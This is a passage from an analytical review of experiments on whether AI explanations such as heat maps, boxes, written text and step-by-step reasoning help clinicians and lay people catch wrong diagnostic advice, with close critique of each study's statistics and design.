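Every type of explanation made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Following a machine even when it is wrong is called automation bias. This bias was strongest with written explanations. When the AI was wrong, they did more harm than the prediction alone, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

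Lay people also failed to tell good written explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations still improved accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

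The overall change depends on how often the AI is right:

change = a · g − (1 − a) · h

where a is the AI's accuracy, g the gain when it is right and h the loss when it is wrong. With the written explanations and an accuracy of ten out of 12, this gives 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points. If g and h stayed the same, an AI that was right only half the time would lower accuracy by 3.9 points with written explanations and 3.0 without. The advice would start to help at an accuracy of about 61% with written explanations and 63% without.

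By this calculation, written explanations give the better average whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth using. But the average weights all errors equally, and being wrongly reassured about a melanoma is far more harmful than making an unnecessary appointment. People may also respond differently to an AI after seeing it make many mistakes.

### Could the physicians have done worse?

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 images of skin diseases, such as Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Their first answer was right for only 11.5% of images without the AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. At least one of their answers was right for 16.1% of images without the AI and about 60% with it.

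Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, and Columbia DBMI describes their expertise as a firewall. However, the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it couldn't have fallen by 21 points, as lay people's did with written explanations.

The experiment was probably too small to detect a fall in the physicians' accuracy. Each physician saw on average 2.5 images with a wrong prediction, and about 38 physicians saw each type of display, which makes roughly 96 such images per display. If the physicians would have judged 11.5% of them correctly unaided, each group started with about 11 correct answers. The lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1 points from an average of 69.7%, a loss of 30%. The same proportional loss would have meant only three or four fewer correct answers per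 group of physicians. If the images that misled the AI were also harder for physicians, each group would have started with fewer correct answers and the fall would have been even smaller.

Accuracy also misses much of the influence of wrong advice. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician first diagnoses eczema, and the AI suggests psoriasis. If the physician switches to psoriasis, she has followed wrong advice, but her score stays at zero. Since the physicians' first answers were wrong almost nine times out of ten, most cases of automation bias would be switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. The researchers could detect these by counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

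Some evidence suggests that the physicians thought for themselves. The AI was right about 79% of the time, yet even with its help, the diagnosis they ranked first was right for only about 33% of images. They must often have ranked something other than the AI's correct diagnosis first. This doesn't show that they could recognise bad advice, because they may have been reluctant to follow any advice.

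Xu and colleagues also classified people as "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI got right. This group included a larger share of the 320 medical students who did the physicians' task than of the physicians, which the researchers attribute to the students' lack of experience. The measure has the same weakness. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would still have about a 74% chance of being wrong on all of the two or three images that the AI got wrong. She would then count as deferential if she got any other image right.

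This also helps to explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI. Among lay people, unaided accuracy was 65.8% for deferential participants and 72.5% for the others. As the researchers suggest, the people who most need help may well be the most easily misled. But less skilled people are also more likely to miss the AI's errors, so some difference in unaided accuracy would appear even if nobody deferred to the AI.

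The order of the advice had less effect than the published accounts suggest. Showing the AI's answer first increased the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points on average, but this was not significant. Among physicians given written explanations, the share rose by 19 points. By the second round, when everyone had seen the same information, accuracy did not depend on the order in either group. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which is a reasonable precaution but only weakly supported by these results.

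The explanations did not clearly help or harm the physicians' accuracy. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the prediction and a written explanation. The difference was 8.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, which is true of the averages. TechFeed goes further, calling written explanations harmful to physicians. Neither report is good evidence that explanations reduce physicians' accuracy.

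Written explanations may have helped physicians judge their own reliability. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was only 0.08 without the AI, but 0.49 with written explanations. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this possible benefit, which could be useful in practice because a physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

Unlike in a clinic, physicians saw a single image without the patient's history and could not examine the skin or ask questions. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more cautious explanation might have misled fewer lay people. A better test of whether clinicians resist wrong advice would use a task they can do well unaided, as in experiments on chest X-rays and mammograms.

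### When asking for an explanation changes the advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit. They gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked unaided. The other three groups received different types of output from GPT-4, which here made the diagnosis as well as explaining it:

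- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a differential diagnosis, which lists the five most likely diseases with a short reason for each;
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought.

Compared with the control group, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the single diagnosis, 2.5 points higher with the list and 12.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning. Only the last difference was significant. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the single diagnosis (p = 0.040), but the evidence for this difference was weaker when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (p = 0.081).

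However, the radiologists did not all receive the same advice, because asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with a single diagnosis and 65% with a list, counting only the first disease listed. The step-by-step group was therefore shown one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases than the single-diagnosis group, which alone could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

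When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the single diagnosis (p = 0.016). But when they analysed only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with a list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis.

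The researchers correctly object that this second analysis leaves out the cases in which the AI's support made the most difference. But because the advice itself differed in those cases, they can't show what the explanation added. An experiment could better isolate the explanation's effect by generating the step-by-step reasoning once, then showing one group the whole text and another only the final diagnosis.

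Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians notice GPT-4's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. With the list of alternative diagnoses, they gave its wrong first diagnosis in 80% of such cases. The list seems to have made the first diagnosis more convincing, rather than making radiologists more open to the others.

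A hospital choosing between formats has little need to know whether a format helps by improving the diagnosis or by explaining it. But anyone who wants to apply the result to LIME, SHAP or a heat map does need to know, because these methods explain a prediction without changing it.

### Few tests of perturbation methods

At most one of these six experiments tested a perturbation method. The neurosurgeons' heat map may have come from such a method, like occlusion or LIME, or from gradients. The dermatology study used Grad-CAM, and the melanoma studies used explanations learned from dermatologists. The throat-infection study showed hand-drawn bar charts, and the radiologists read text from a language model.

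This is partly because researchers seldom test explanations on people. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review of 37 studies that applied explanation methods to skin cancer images. Only three of those studies measured the effect on human performance or confidence. In addition, Ud Din and colleagues found that only a minority of the explanations clinicians have evaluated come from perturbation methods.

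Some of these results may carry over to perturbation methods. Gradient methods and methods that cover parts of the image both show a doctor a coloured patch on a scan, so they could persuade her equally well. But they might colour different patches, which would affect whether she learns anything true about the model. Researchers could separate persuasion from information by showing one group LIME's maps, a second group maps in the same style with randomly placed patches, and a third group the prediction alone. If both kinds of map changed decisions equally, the benefit would not come from LIME's analysis of the model.

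## Experiments in which the AI advice is wrong

An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive will help as long as the AI is right. But the main safety argument for showing explanations to clinicians is that they let clinicians catch the model's mistakes, for example by revealing that the model based a pneumonia prediction on the patient's shoulder. Experiments testing this claim have mostly used heat maps such as Grad-CAM, boxes hand-drawn by radiologists, and written text, rather than perturbation methods.

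### Why average accuracy can hide missed errors

Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 patients. Given its advice without an explanation, doctors correctly diagnose 81 of those 90 patients and 5 of the other 10. With an explanation, they correctly diagnose 84 and 3. Their average accuracy rises from 86% to 87%, although they catch fewer of the AI's errors. An experiment must therefore report the results for right and wrong advice separately. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their throat-infection study, in which all the advice was right, could not do this.

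Studies also need to measure how often doctors follow right advice, because a doctor who distrusts all advice will follow wrong advice less often too. Suppose doctors follow 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and an explanation lowers these rates to 80% and 40%. Among the same 100 patients, the explanation prevents one wrong diagnosis but leads doctors to reject nine more right ones. An explanation helps doctors catch errors only if it lowers the rate at which they follow wrong advice much more than the rate at which they follow right advice.

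### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms the radiologists graded correctly.

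| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so these percentages are imprecise.

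Doctors can also be misled when the AI fails to mark anything. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, that used 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, the median reader detected 71% of the cancers without the AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked less closely at these mammograms. Because the AI didn't mark the cancer, an explanation of its marks can't help here.

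### Boxes or comparison images on chest X-rays

In 2022, researchers randomly assigned 220 physicians (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine) to one of two types of explanation for an AI's chest X-ray diagnoses. One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the disease next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found them similar. The researchers classed these comparisons as global explanations, meant to show how the AI works in general.

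A panel of radiologists wrote the advice and three radiologists prepared the explanations, so no AI was involved. Each physician read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The researchers also displayed a randomly chosen confidence between 65% and 94%. The table shows how often the physicians' final diagnosis was correct.

| Advice | Boxes | Comparison with a typical X-ray |
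|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI advice was right, boxes had a clear advantage of 7.5 points. This falls to 3.7 points without two of the eight cases, a broken rib and a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest). A box may be particularly useful for a broken rib, which is small and easy to overlook.

When the advice was wrong, the experiment did not find a significant difference between readings with and without boxes. There were only 429 such readings, and a rough calculation that treats them as independent gives a range from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. The researchers suspect that boxes encourage uncritical trust, because physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. But their measure of trust divides agreement by the time spent on the advice. A box takes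 less time to look at than a second X-ray, so the measure can rise even if physicians don't trust the advice more.

The effect of the boxes also depended on the confidence the AI displayed. When the advice was right, boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the displayed confidence was high, and the radiologists only if it was not. The researchers had chosen the confidence at random, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A physician more easily convinced by a high number would benefit when the advice was right and be harmed when it was wrong.

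Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment can compare boxes with typical X-rays but cannot show whether either was better than the advice alone.

### Heat maps that revealed a biased model

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) tested the safety claim more directly. They gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 clinicians saw these ratings with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray.

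Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common at that age, so an attentive clinician could notice that something was wrong.

The clinicians were right about 73% of the time unaided. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, that a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help clinicians recover from this decline.

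To catch the bias, a clinician would have had to notice that the heat map highlighted bone rather than lung, realise that thin bones reveal a patient's age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A heat map helps only with the first step. Even then, a highlighted rib can look like highlighted lung tissue, because the ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray.

### Right and wrong explanations of right and wrong advice

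*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the explanation was correct separately from whether the advice was correct. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added, and 20 with both added. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time.

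Three radiologists had rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for clinical correctness, which is different from faithfulness. The researchers split the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, which gives four combinations.

| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but its explanation scored well. Such cases show that an explanation can describe the image correctly even when the diagnosis is wrong. If a model mistakes one cause of a cloudy lung for another, it may still be using the right part of the image, in which case even a perfectly faithful heat map would not reveal the error.

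Accuracy averaged over all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four displays, but this average combined effects in opposite directions. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the written explanation was one of the better ones, they agreed with the wrong advice 10.1 points more often than with no explanation.

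In misleading and confusing cases, where the quality of the heat map did not match that of the advice, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a heat map than without an explanation. In revealing and convincing cases, a heat map combined with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points. Participants seem to have compared the heat maps with the X-ray and treated a poor match as a warning. They were less critical of text, and agreed with the AI more often when its advice came with a written explanation (67.3%, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays).

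On average, participants also liked the system with written explanations best and ranked the one with heat maps last. They judged the heat-map system to be less accurate, although all four systems were equally accurate.

The researchers chose X-rays so that all levels of explanation quality were well represented, but wrong advice still tended to have worse explanations. The four combinations of right or wrong advice with a right or wrong explanation also contained different X-rays. A statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty, but pairing the same wrong diagnosis with both a good and a bad explanation would give stronger evidence.

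In a hospital, how useful a poor heat map is as a warning depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the map looks wrong for 60% of the AI's errors and 20% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 70% of the time, as in this experiment, 56% of the maps that look wrong come with an error. If the AI is right 95% of the time, only 14% do, so a doctor who rejected the advice whenever the map looked wrong would usually reject a correct answer.

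### A mammography study in which heat maps helped

The most favourable result for heat maps comes from a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues in *European Radiology*, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heat maps.

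The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS. In some of these cases the radiologist saw the recommendation before making a decision, and in others only afterwards. The table shows how often the wrong recommendation led the radiologist to a wrong decision.

| Recommendation shown | AI alone | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
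| After the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The errors fell by about half. But all participants used the heat maps in the last session, after reading each mammogram twice and working with an AI that was often wrong. They may have remembered some images or learned to distrust the AI, and no comparison group read the mammograms twice with the AI alone.

Only six people, two at each level of experience, made the 180 decisions in each cell. An adjusted analysis gave odds ratios of 0.56 and 0.61. Applying these to the rates for AI alone gives a fall to about 24%, not 17% or 18%.

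The way the researchers created the errors may have made them easier to spot. They changed the recommendation by hand. Unless they also changed the heat map, it still showed the evidence for the AI's original answer, and a radiologist could notice the mismatch. When a real model makes a mistake, the heat map and the recommendation come from the same faulty calculation and may agree.

The radiologists could also have made fewer errors because they trusted the AI less in general. On cases where the recommendations were unaltered, their accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with advice and heat maps, so they had not simply stopped using the AI. To tell whether they rejected more correct advice in the last session, one would need to compare the 90.1% with their accuracy on the same cases with advice alone.

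### Persuaded, inattentive or uninformed

Explanations often fail to protect clinicians from wrong AI advice, for three possible reasons. The explanations may make advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, clinicians may ignore them, or the explanations may contain no sign of the error.

Physicians who received the same correct advice did better with boxes than with comparison images, which suggests that they did not simply ignore the explanations. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, the time participants spent per X-ray also rose with the amount they had to look at, from 36 seconds without an explanation to 43 with text and a heat map. Inattention may still explain the result with the biased models, because a clinician who did not look at the heat map could not have noticed that it highlighted bone.

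Persuasion best accounts for the results with written explanations. Text made clinicians more likely to agree with wrong advice, and it had the same effect on lay people in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues. It also helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. But persuasion can't explain why poor heat maps made clinicians less likely to accept advice. That drop in acceptance suggests the clinicians were using what the maps showed.

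The third explanation accounts for misleading cases, in which the map or text looks right but the diagnosis is wrong. It doesn't account for the biased models, whose heat maps did contain a sign of the error. The difference may come from what the researchers asked people to do. After every X-ray, Kayser and colleagues' participants rated how much the explanation had helped them decide whether the AI was right or wrong. This reminded them to look for mistakes, much like Adebayo and colleagues' warning about false signals, but a busy doctor would not have such a reminder.

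In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers checked for blind trust by giving clinicians false explanations of AI advice on insulin doses. The explanations listed each feature's contribution to the recommended dose, so they resembled SHAP's output more than a heat map does. The researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the clinicians. They did this in only ten cases, too few to show whether explanations persuade clinicians regardless of content.

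### Committing to a diagnosis first

Asking clinicians to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's may not protect them from wrong advice. In the mammography study, wrong recommendations had nearly the same effect whether radiologists saw them before or after making a decision (36.1% and 33.9% with AI alone). The two figures measure slightly different things, because a radiologist who agrees with a wrong recommendation that she saw first might have made the same mistake unaided, whereas one who abandons a correct decision has clearly been influenced. Xu and colleagues also found that the order made no difference to final accuracy.

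*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. Each person gave an answer before seeing any AI output, then saw a Grad-CAM heat map and answered again, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The researchers deliberately used an AI that performed poorly on clinical images, and it was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

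| | Own answer | After heat map | After AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Everyone, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, but their accuracy still fell when the advice was wrong, though not by a statistically significant amount. The fall was larger among students, who also said more often that the AI had changed their minds. The first two columns count answers about single images and the last counts answers about whole examinations, so the last column is not directly comparable with the first two. Many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, which may be one reason for their low accuracy.

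When an X-ray showed an abnormality and people saw the heat map before the AI's diagnosis, their accuracy fell significantly after the heat map, then rose above its starting level once they saw the diagnosis. Showing the heat map first exposed this drop, which most experiments can't detect. The drop can't have come from people adopting the AI's answer, because they didn't know it yet. The heat map may have confused them or drawn their attention away from the injury.

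Having readers commit to an answer before they see the AI's output also shows how the AI influences them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who graded mammograms, then saw the AI's output and explained any changes. When they changed a grade, they were about as likely to say the AI had pointed out something they had missed as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they usually cited trust in the AI.

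Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists record their impression before seeing the AI's, and that training include cases in which the two disagree. A hospital that records doctors' diagnoses before and after they see the AI's advice can compare both with the confirmed result and count how often doctors change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.
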